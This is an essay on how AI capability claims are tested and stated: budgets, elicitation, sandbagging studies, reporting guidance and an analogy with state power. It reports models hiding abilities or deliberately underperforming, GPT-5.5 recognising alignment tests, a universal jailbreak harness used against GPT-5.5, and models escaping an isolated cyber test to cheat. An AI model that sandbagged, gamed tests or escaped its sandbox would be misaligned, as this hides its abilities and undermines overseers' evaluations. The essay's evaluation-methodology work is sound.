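| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems from that benchmark. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already allow large budgets for them. HealthBench had the clearest plateau, with more than 600 times the usual budget making almost no difference.

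Even a plateau in scores as a model uses more tokens doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely helped, but the share of attempts that exceeded a set standard was 14 percentage points higher when judged by the best answer instead of the first. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user would get this gain only by recognising the best answer. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may result from how they ran the test, and that other tools or ways of using tokens could produce larger gains.

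Feedback also affected how much the extra tokens helped. In half of the runs, the models learned after each submission whether it was right. With this feedback, the larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 8.3 without it. An attacker often gets such feedback automatically, because a break-in attempt either works or doesn't, while a patient asking a chatbot for a diagnosis usually gets none. The same model with the same budget may therefore gain more from persistence when attacking a system than when diagnosing a patient.

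On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The gain from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (3.3 doublings) would therefore take a billion tokens to repeat, and ten billion to repeat again. Testers can't keep raising the budget indefinitely. But each step costs ten times as much as the last, so an attacker's funds also limit what they can get from the model.

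### How much does one success cost?

A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the first success takes about 3.3 attempts on average (1/0.3).

At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Attempts at The Last Ones had twice that limit and may have cost more, so these prices are only illustrative. At $60 an attempt, a success would cost $200 on average. If a system succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, a success would cost about $6,000. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success because a low success rate can still matter if the attacker can afford to repeat the attempt.

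The figure of 3.3 attempts per success is uncertain. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, or from 15 attempts per success to fewer than two. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the tokens it uses. That was true in AISI's simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, the first failure might alert a defender who then blocks further attempts. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already reach.

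### Experiments with hidden abilities

Besides setting the wrong budget, testers may have missed a better prompt, a better tool or a small amount of extra training that would have raised the score. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that such changes can improve AI systems a great deal without expensive retraining. A tester who has failed to get a result from a model usually can't tell whether a better method exists.

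Researchers can study this problem by hiding an ability in a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the researchers knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance other methods recovered without it.

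Further training worked well on these models, most of which had about seven billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. This recovered most of the performance unless the model's early attempts were too poor. Training on bad examples worked less well, however many the researchers used.

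Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder version of the exercise. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability, and another team had to find out which. Rewording the prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden ability. Training on one correct example of the tested task recovered all the missing performance in both models, but the investigators ran out of time to try it on one of them. A later check showed that it would have worked. Training on a different task helped with the model that underperformed widely but had almost no effect on the one that underperformed on a single test. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered nothing and lowered most scores, though it had worked in some earlier studies.

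It takes fewer resources to write the first words of the answer and have the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses this method on models with hidden abilities because it needs no training or examples, and finds that it recovers part of the lost performance.

These results are encouraging for testers who can retrain a model and already have a correct answer to show it. But such testers may be in the weakest position where the question matters most, because nobody can write a worked example of something that no human expert can do. Human examples may also teach a model a worse method than its own. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that AI systems on one set of research tasks ran the scoring program about eight times as often as people did, so imitating people might have lowered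 their scores. Taylor and colleagues add that an ability somebody has locked with a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for other reasons.

### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

A higher score after training could mean that the model already had the skill or that it learned it during training. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, training on one example also raised the scores of some models that had no hidden abilities, by ten points in one case. On noughts and crosses, most models went from losing often to winning nearly always. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in its one example. One of the two models with hidden abilities gained 36 points on a hacking test after training, compared with only 13 from the password.

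*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that a tester who examines only a model's behaviour may be unable to tell a hidden ability from an absent one. It proposes measuring how much information the model has to take in before its performance improves. *Bits That Count* uses this measure and finds that, when the skill is already there, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a model's performance before and after full training. A hundred parameters can hardly contain the rules of programming, so most of the skill must have been in the network already.

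The amount of information used to teach a system a task has to be compared with the size of the task. In noughts and crosses, for example, the player who moves first has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 possible sequences of squares to choose from. Fewer than ten bits can therefore specify a winning sequence against a fixed opponent, which is enough to teach a system that task from nothing.

What a user can do to a model determines whether the distinction between revealing a skill and teaching it matters. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary would not, because it supplies the skill being tested. They note that this definition suits people who can only send prompts to a model. Somebody who has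 downloaded the model's parameters can also retrain it. For that person, a skill that appears after training on one example is effectively present, whether the example revealed it or taught it.

### If the model recognises the test

A model may also do worse on purpose when a high score would have consequences, in which case a low score would not be evidence of inability. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had information that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered every question in two sets correctly and scored 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found clear signs in the model's written reasoning that it had recognised a test of its alignment. It found none in comparison samples without the incentive.

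The model scored so close to 100% that it can't have been holding much back on those questions. The 52% makes it harder to generalise from those questions to others, because a model that recognises one test may behave differently in a test it doesn't recognise, or where more is at stake. Nearly perfect scores on easy questions also don't show what the model would do on a hard task, where deliberate failure can look the same as real failure. Awareness alone is not evidence that GPT-5.5 underperformed anywhere, but it removes one reason to assume that it didn't.

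### What a finite number of tests can justify

Even if the model is not holding back and the harness and budget are fixed, a tester sees only some of the tasks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out when that is enough. They define a capability as a summary, such as the average success rate or the worst result, of how a model responds across a stated family of tasks. They call it an intrinsic property of the model, but only with respect to the chosen family, and they assume that the evaluator knows the whole family in advance.

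A system's average success rate on a family of tasks is easy to estimate. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 randomly drawn tasks are enough to measure it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the family contains billions of tasks.

Estimating the average separately for several groups of users can take much more work. If m groups have no tasks in common, the tester needs roughly m times as many tests. If their tasks overlap, one shared test can serve them all. To measure the overlap, Wu and colleagues compare how often each task z occurs in a group's work, p(z), with how often it occurs in the shared test, q(z):

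χ² = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

This is zero if the group's mix of tasks matches the test exactly. V is the value for the worst-matched group when the tester has chosen the best possible test. A number of tests proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

is then enough to estimate every group's average to within ε, with at most a probability δ of missing that accuracy for any of them. Suppose there are ten groups, and no task is more than twice as common in any group's work as in the shared test. Then 1 + V is at most 2. With ten groups that share nothing, it is 10.

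A claim without exceptions, such as "This system always adds correctly", is hard to confirm by testing because it covers every sum and the errors may be rare. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to pair two numbers below roughly a million. If a system gets 1,000 of these sums wrong, a tester choosing sums at random needs about a billion tries to find an error. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the questions cleverly doesn't solve the problem if the system could be any of a wide enough range of programs. Stronger guarantees require some knowledge of how the system's answers to different questions are connected.

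The same arithmetic applies to the claim that a system never succeeds, because the successes may be the rare cases. A password-locked model, for example, shows its hidden ability only when the prompt contains the password. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, so a million guesses would have one chance in 209,000 of including the right one. Yet Greenblatt and colleagues could often recover most of the hidden ability by retraining the model on one worked example. The proof concerns evaluators who can only ask the model questions and see its answers. How strongly a tester can claim that a capability is absent therefore depends on their access to the model, sometimes more than on the number of questions they ask.

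### A "cannot" with limits

Nobody can test the claim "the model cannot attack a computer network" unless it specifies limits on the attacker's skill, access and budget. A testable version might be that a person with no more skill than the testers, using the developer's service with its present tools and $10,000 to spend, has less than a 1% chance of taking over a given kind of network.

That claim is still hard to establish. At $60 an attempt, $10,000 pays for 166 attempts, and a success rate of 1% per attempt would give the attacker an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.006%. Showing this from failures alone would take around 50,000 attempts and cost $3 million. Testers can learn more from each attempt by recording how far the system gets. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps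 on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. If a system never got past the third step, even with several times the attacker's budget, that would be much better evidence of inability than the same number of failures at the last step.

The limit on skill requires comparing the testers with the attackers. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a testing team can stand in for attackers only if it is at least as capable as they are. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, but no team can stand in for everyone doing machine learning research. Redwood Research therefore applies such limits only to a fixed deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay the same, and recommends repeating the tests as harnesses and training methods improve. A developer that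 keeps the model on its own servers can respond to the new results, while one that has published the parameters can still repeat the tests but can't withdraw the copies.

Testers can allow for some improvements in advance. If a run failed because the harness cut off the instructions, a small repair might have made it succeed, so it is safer to count it as a success. There is no obvious small repair for a run that failed because the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea. Counting the easily fixed failures as successes keeps the estimate valid for longer, though testers still have to judge which failures those are. The estimate will still become outdated as prices fall, because $10,000 buys more tokens each year.

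Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, and by June AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model's parameters. CyberScoop reports that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. This didn't strictly refute the earlier negative result on Cooling Tower, since the newer checkpoint was a different model with the same name. But anyone who remembered that result as "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have been wrong within three months.

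## How do evaluators state the task and the conditions?

AISI's report on Mythos Preview stated the number of attempts, the token budget and that there were no defenders, but people repeating the result can easily omit these details. Since 2024, developers, testing organisations and governments have published advice on what evaluators should do and report. Most of it concerns what the tested system is given, such as its harness, tools and budget. It covers users much less thoroughly, even though the trials with patients, laboratory novices and programmers found that results depend heavily on the users.

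### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to say which of three kinds of claim a test supports, because each kind needs a different harness.

A capability claim is that a system can do a type of task when testers have drawn out its best performance. To test this, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup, including the "budget a capable user would reasonably use". A comparison claim is that one system does better than another under shared conditions. Testers must keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and they use either one harness for every system or a set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand. A safeguard claim is that a system's protections will hold against an attack, so testers must use the strongest attack the relevant adversary could mount.

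Under this scheme, Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 supports a capability claim, and its score of 62.7% supports a comparison. OpenAI accepts comparisons between systems in separately optimised setups if the report states that the setups were optimised separately.

OpenAI illustrates claims about safeguards with AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single prompting pattern that made the model produce harmful cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a harness that inserted the pattern into each request and preserved it over long exchanges. A test with simple prompts would have shown only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI adds that testing with too large a budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it would be in practice.

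The playbook lists many details for a report, including the claim, the tasks, the model, its reasoning setting, the harness, the tools, the safeguards and the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money. OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they looked for reward hacking, refusals and leaked answers, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. A report with all of this would describe the tested system almost completely.

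A report could list every technical setting and still not describe the user. OpenAI doesn't define a "capable user", who might be a programmer with a year's practice or a whole security team. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better when they received the complete scenario than when patients described it. Without a description of the user, readers might not know which of those two situations a report covers. OpenAI also makes its list subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception broad enough to allow a report to omit almost any item.

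OpenAI wrote this advice about tests of its own products. It asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline for its models in Codex, reasoning that customers are likely to use Codex and would learn little from results obtained through a bare interface. This seems reasonable as a minimum for OpenAI's models, since evaluators can add other harnesses. OpenAI also suggests using Codex's open-source command-line version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' systems. That suggestion is harder to accept, because a harness can help one company's models much more than another's, as Starace found.

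The advice partly works against OpenAI's interests, however. Strong elicitation produces flattering scores for a product launch, but it also makes a model more likely to be found dangerous enough that the developer has to add safeguards or delay the release.

### Did the testers try hard enough?

A report can name the harness and budget without showing that the testers used them well. Under METR's 2024 guidelines on this problem, testers improve the system on practice tasks and then measure it on a separate set, where they still correct failures that are easy to fix.

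METR also describes failures that testers can easily fix for one task but not for all. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others. Testers may either correct such failures in the final test as well or try to fix them on the practice tasks. On the practice tasks, they can stop after dealing with the five most important causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing.

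The testers then read every imperfect run from the final set and write down why it fell short. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests that another team later try to do so. The declaration is more useful than a remark that the testers "made every effort", because a second team can prove it wrong. METR had not carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

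METR's best-known work since then, on time horizons, aims instead to compare systems. Each batch of estimates uses the same tasks and scoring, and a small set of reusable harnesses. This makes systems easier to compare but does not get the best performance out of each one. METR also publishes how its estimates change under other assumptions, as it did with the three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

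*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets a minimum level and a stricter one that earns full credit. At minimum, a report must list the elicitation methods, say whether the testers used scaffolding, and describe any extra training. For agents, it must also outline the tools and the environment. The standard also requires reports to state any limits on resources. Outsiders can rarely verify that testers have drawn out everything a model can do, so the standard is meant to give them enough detail to judge the attempt against both good practice and the skill of realistic attackers. The comparison with attackers is important because results from a method that only a leading laboratory could use are little evidence of what a lone criminal could do.

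### What governments recommend

Ten governments and government bodies, including those of the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, work together on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends that testers always mark the outputs of different models by the same criteria. It says that whether testers should also give every model the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

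The Network also recommends AISI's protocol for preventing testers from tuning a system to the questions used for its reported score. Testers set aside two to five questions for exploration, use 70% to 80% for tuning, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final measurement. These shares are only a rule of thumb, and the final score is less precise because it is based on fewer questions. For example, a benchmark with 200 questions might leave 50 for the final test, and a score near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

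A success rate depends on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. Suppose a system succeeds in 30% of independent attempts at a task. If the task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the rate rises to 83%. If at least three of the five must succeed, it falls to 16%. The Network therefore asks evaluators to state how they combined the attempts. It also asks them to say whether safeguards were on and to name the company that ran the model for the test, because different companies may offer the same model with different limits on input length, or with its parameters stored less precisely to save money.

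The Network's detailed advice covers only existing automated tests, mostly question-and-answer tests. It leaves out red-team tests of safeguards and uplift studies, and refers evaluators elsewhere for the special problems of agents. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know what a score means for a patient or a burglar.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a similar document and announced a draft for public comment in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks better suited to stable, easily checked tasks than to work that involves people. NIST recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and avoid extending them beyond what the benchmark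 covers. It also treats the limit on computing power as part of the test. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, which prevents one system from beating another just by using more computing power.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that two systems with the same success rate can differ in an important way. With a 70% success rate, one may fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The online shop's owner could give the first system only the faults it handles well, but would have to check all of the second system's work. The Princeton researchers recommend repeating each task, as they did five times in their own study of 14 models. That study found that newer models'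 accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their reliability improved only slightly.

NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risks defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". The Princeton researchers quote this definition, which NIST took from an international standard. Reliability in this sense assumes some conditions of use, as the fragility of a glass does.

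NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. According to Executive Gov, NIST warns that the two figures may differ and need different calculations. Evaluators who report a single percentage should therefore state which of the two it is.

The part of NIST that tests leading models, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports some of these choices in its evaluations. In its results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI notes that it averaged scores on ARC-AGI-2 differently from the test's official method, and that it estimated one kind of result from a subset of the questions. Without that note, a reader might attribute a difference from the official score to the model.

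Evaluators also need to state which safeguards were in place. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if somebody stole it or defeated its protections, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could get from the product.

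Some official tests also measure less than their developers set out to study. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI (formerly CAISI). A researcher at Scale says they wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The leading models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, which measures their accuracy but not how much they would help a novice.

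In August 2026, NIST published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in which an organisation first decides what it needs to know and then assembles tests to match. Using this method, the shop's owner would start with checkout faults and the programmer who has to approve the repairs, and only then look for a benchmark.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The code has more force than most of the other advice because companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting legal duties.

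The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions also hold in the real world. Under the appendix, companies should also elicit as much from a model as realistic misusers could, and test it with tools and scaffolding like those in its expected use. These requirements come closer than the technical guidance to making evaluators name an actor and a setting, though a company still has to decide which misusers are realistic.

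Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Part of the case for similarity is comparable benchmark performance. But two models can have comparable scores in one harness and quite different scores in another, which is the problem the appendix is meant to address.

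The law firm BCLP explains that signatories send a report on a model's risks to the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market. The office can therefore examine conditions that a company doesn't want to publish. Buyers and outside researchers have to rely on what the company publishes.

### What do safety thresholds specify?

Developers also publish thresholds for how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

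A model with tools reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The levels therefore differ partly in the target and partly in how much work a human still has to do.

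These definitions specify tasks, targets, tools and human help, but no budget or success rate. It is therefore unclear whether a model would count if it broke into a hardened system once in a thousand attempts, at a cost of a million dollars. Words such as "many" and "reasonably" also leave room for judgement. OpenAI needs some flexibility because it can't foresee every test, but two careful evaluators with the same results could place a model at different levels.

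Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, depend more on who is using the model. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns help to better-equipped groups with expert support who want to make new weapons that could do far more damage. A model's ability to explain standard laboratory methods might matter a great deal for CB-1 but hardly at all for CB-2, since experts already know those methods. Tests for the two thresholds therefore need different participants.

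The word "significant" is hard to interpret in both. The wording of CB-1 doesn't settle whether the 1.42-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated would be significant help, even if a larger trial confirmed it. Naming the actor makes the threshold much clearer, but someone still has to choose how much uplift would cross it.

### How much closer to a particular harm?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, proposes that every test of dangerous capabilities center on the actor. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares a harmful outcome to a gate that an actor climbs a ladder to reach. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, access and staff. A state already has many of them and a novice has few, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. The height of the gate represents how hard it is for that actor to cause the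 harm, not how bad the harm would be.

An evaluator following this approach names the harm and the actor, lists what the actor already has, and identifies the bottleneck that the model eases. The evaluator then measures the change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required expertise. Finally, the evaluator records which human and physical obstacles remain and asks whether the same capability would also help defenders.

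Evaluators need to specify the harm, as two results from biology show. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. If 10% would have succeeded without the model, about 34% would have succeeded with it. Yet the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on completing the practical work. Both results can be true of the same novice, because the first concerns a written plan and the second a finished product.

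The answer changes again for experts. CSIS describes researchers who used models trained on genetic data to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The models supplied the designs, but the group already had a laboratory. A novice couldn't have repeated this with the models alone, because the work also required specialised training of the models, DNA synthesis and laboratory screening.

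The ladder can mislead by suggesting that each new rung brings the actor a little closer. Often one resource can't replace another. A perfect design is of no use to someone who can't obtain the DNA, whatever other resources they have.

In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the testing company Irregular lists the combinations of capabilities that would be enough for each kind of attack. A system is a threat if it has every capability in at least one combination. For example, an AI that can only write deceptive emails can't carry out a fully autonomous attack on a company's network, but it may be able to once it can also exploit software and move between computers.

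Irregular decides whether a system is capable enough by plotting its success rate at each level of difficulty and finding the level at which the curve crosses a required rate, such as 10%. Suppose a system succeeds on 100%, 90%, 55%, 12% and 0% of tasks at levels 1 to 5. Its capability level is 4 if the required rate is 10%, but 3 if it is 50%. Irregular admits that a single number loses information, but decision-makers often need one. Evaluators who publish a level should at least report the required rate with it.

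### Writing out one claim

"Model X can carry out cyberattacks" leaves almost everything open. "Model X" could mean any version, with any harness and with its safeguards on or off. "Can" doesn't specify a user, a budget or a success rate. "Carry out" might mean finishing the attack or helping with a step, and "cyberattacks" covers both guessing a weak password and shutting down a power station. An invented test could support a full claim like this:

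> In September 2026, the 1 September version of model X took control of the main server in a simulated network of 20 office computers in 9 of 30 attempts. Success meant changing a marked file on that server without exploiting a fault in the simulation. A network administrator with no hacking experience wrote the opening instruction and then did not intervene. The model had a command line, a network scanner and a harness that condensed long conversations, but no internet access. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens and 24 hours, and cost $150 on average. The developer's cyber safeguards were off, and nobody defended the network.

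With 9 successes in 30 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 49%. At $150 an attempt, a success would cost $500 on average if the attacker could keep trying. An expert with the same equipment could do at least as well on that network by sending the same instruction. The claim does not establish this for a defended network or for the public version with its safeguards on. If the developer updates the model in October, readers can tell from the date that the result may no longer apply.

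The claim also doesn't measure uplift. If half of all such administrators could take over the network in a day with free software, the model's 30% would be much less alarming.

Evaluators should also check that the stated conditions were the real ones. According to CSIS, in July 2026 models in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped from an environment that was meant to be isolated, gained internet access and obtained information that helped them cheat. A report that listed "no internet access" as a condition of that test would have been wrong, even though the testers intended it. The full claim about model X therefore needs logs that show the actual conditions.

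### Is a full statement worth the trouble?

The full claim takes more than a hundred words, and some of the evidence for it is expensive to gather. Running every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and METR's 2024 guidelines require somebody to read every imperfect run in the final set. The International Network acknowledges that many outside evaluators have little money, but does not say which practices they should prioritize.

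Most of the expense, however, comes from testing more conditions, and very little from stating the conditions already tested. An evaluator who ran one harness once can say so in a sentence. Software can record the model's version, settings and token use automatically. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also lets a developer describe conditions shared by several tests once per report. A small organisation can therefore make an honest, narrow claim at little cost, even if it can't afford the testing that a broad claim would need.

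If every evaluator chooses a different actor, network and budget, nobody can rank the models. This is a drawback of tailoring tests to each use, as NIST's August draft proposes. Leaving the conditions out hides the problem but doesn't make the results comparable. Evaluators who want a ranking can agree on common conditions and state them, as METR does, and can run a second test in the best setup for each system, as ARC Prize now does.

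The most difficult objection to stating the task and conditions in full is that some details need to stay secret. The harness that AISI built against GPT-5.5's safeguards would be useful to an attacker, and a benchmark loses its value once its questions leak into models' training data. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for auditing without publishing instructions for misuse. For the claim about model X, the evaluator could publish the success rule, token limit and number of attempts, and give the prompts and network details only to an auditor or regulator. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private but has described the subjects they cover.

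Some of the summary figures are sensitive too. Criminals who read that a successful attack costs $500 learn that it is worth trying and how long to persist. An evaluator may be right to publish only a range, or to delay the figure until the developer has improved the safeguards. The public then has to trust whoever saw the full report, and a developer can hide a weak test by claiming that the details are sensitive. An evaluator can make that harder by listing which conditions the public version omits and who has checked them.

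## Does the comparison with the power of states hold?

Stating the task and conditions in full takes a paragraph, and many readers would rather have a single number. Scholars of international politics have produced single numbers for the power of states since the 1960s, although Harold and Margaret Sprout objected that a state's capabilities depend on what it wants others to do. We can learn about AI scores from how well those numbers have worked only to the extent that AI models resemble states.

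### Adding up a state

The University of Denver's Korbel School says the most popular measures of state power in quantitative research are the size of a country's economy and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2022, gives a CINC score for every state in every year. The score combines six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. To calculate it, an analyst divides the state's figure for each indicator by the total for all states, then averages the six shares. For example, a state with 20% of the world's people, 12% of its city dwellers, 30% of its iron and steel production, 10% of its energy use, 8% of its soldiers and 4% of its military spending would score 0.14, because the six shares average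 14%.

A mistake in any one indicator can change the score substantially. An early version of the data listed 15.2 million military personnel for Russia in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. According to Correlates of War, correcting this one value out of 72,000 lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Because each indicator has a weight of one sixth, the typo must have added roughly 36 percentage points to Russia's share of the world's military personnel.

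The equal weights rest on an unstated premise about war. They count a percentage point of the world's steel as much as a percentage point of its military spending, which makes most sense for wars in which big factories equip big armies. The index comes from research on wars between major powers from 1820 to 1965, many of which were of that kind. Baldwin noticed the same unstated premise in theories of the balance of power, which often take power to mean the capacity to win wars.

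In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley objects that such indicators are gross figures, which count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and defend its own people. He proposes measuring net resources, and as a rough substitute he multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. The table compares two invented states.

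| State | GDP | Population | GDP per person | GDP × GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Q | 8 | 2 | 4 | 32 |

P has the larger economy, but Q leads by 32 to 10 on Beckley's measure. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have equal economies, the one with more people scores lower. In CINC, extra people raise the score. Whether a large population is a strength or a burden may depend on whether the state needs many soldiers or money for research.

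Beckley tested his measure against the outcomes of past disputes and wars, and found that it identified the winner more often than GDP or CINC did. In the nineteenth century, for example, China had a larger economy than Britain but was much poorer per person, and Britain repeatedly forced concessions from it. His results are good evidence that the measure suits such contests. But they don't show that Q is 3.2 times as powerful as P, or even that Q is stronger in every dispute, since each would have one vote in the United Nations General Assembly.

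A better choice of weights can also improve predictions without new data. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* summarises research by Carroll and Kenkel (2019), who found that the standard ratio of two states' capabilities predicted the outcomes of conflicts no better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a score from the same sources specifically to predict how disputes end, and it did better. The data on steel and soldiers contained useful information that was mostly lost in the general-purpose ratio. This supports the weak form of the Sprouts' claim, because naming the purpose made the estimate more accurate.

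### Kitchen's two fallacies

In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Nicholas Kitchen (2026) argues that no formula will produce a sound measure of national power in the abstract. He thinks analysts tend to confuse power either with its successful use (the exercise fallacy) or with the resources that produce it, such as soldiers, diplomats or money (the vehicle fallacy).

Kitchen compares a power resource to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf. The whiskey can make somebody drunk, but only if they drink it, and its effect depends on their weight, their experience of alcohol and the company they are in. The whiskey isn't harmless just because nobody has opened it, but nobody can predict from the label alone how drunk a particular guest will get. Kitchen treats power as a probability of prevailing in given circumstances. Voudouris and colleagues define an AI system's capability similarly, as the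 probability of a behaviour in a given context.

Analysts are especially tempted to commit the vehicle fallacy when they use a substitute for the resource itself. Military spending rises when a project overruns its budget or an official steals from it, but neither makes the armed forces more capable. When Nigeria revised its method of calculating GDP in 2014, the figure immediately rose by 89%. Kitchen remarks that no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful. Beckley's formula squares GDP, so his measure of Nigeria's power would have risen about 3.6-fold.

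Kitchen illustrates the exercise fallacy with Vietnam. The United States failed to achieve its aims there, but he thinks few people would call it less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. This comes close to the excuse that Baldwin objected to, in which no defeat counts against an estimate of power. Treating power as a probability partly answers Baldwin's objection. A state with an 80% chance of winning loses one time in five, so a single defeat doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. But checking whether the estimate was right requires stating it in advance and comparing many such estimates with what happened.

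### Domains, net assessment and war games

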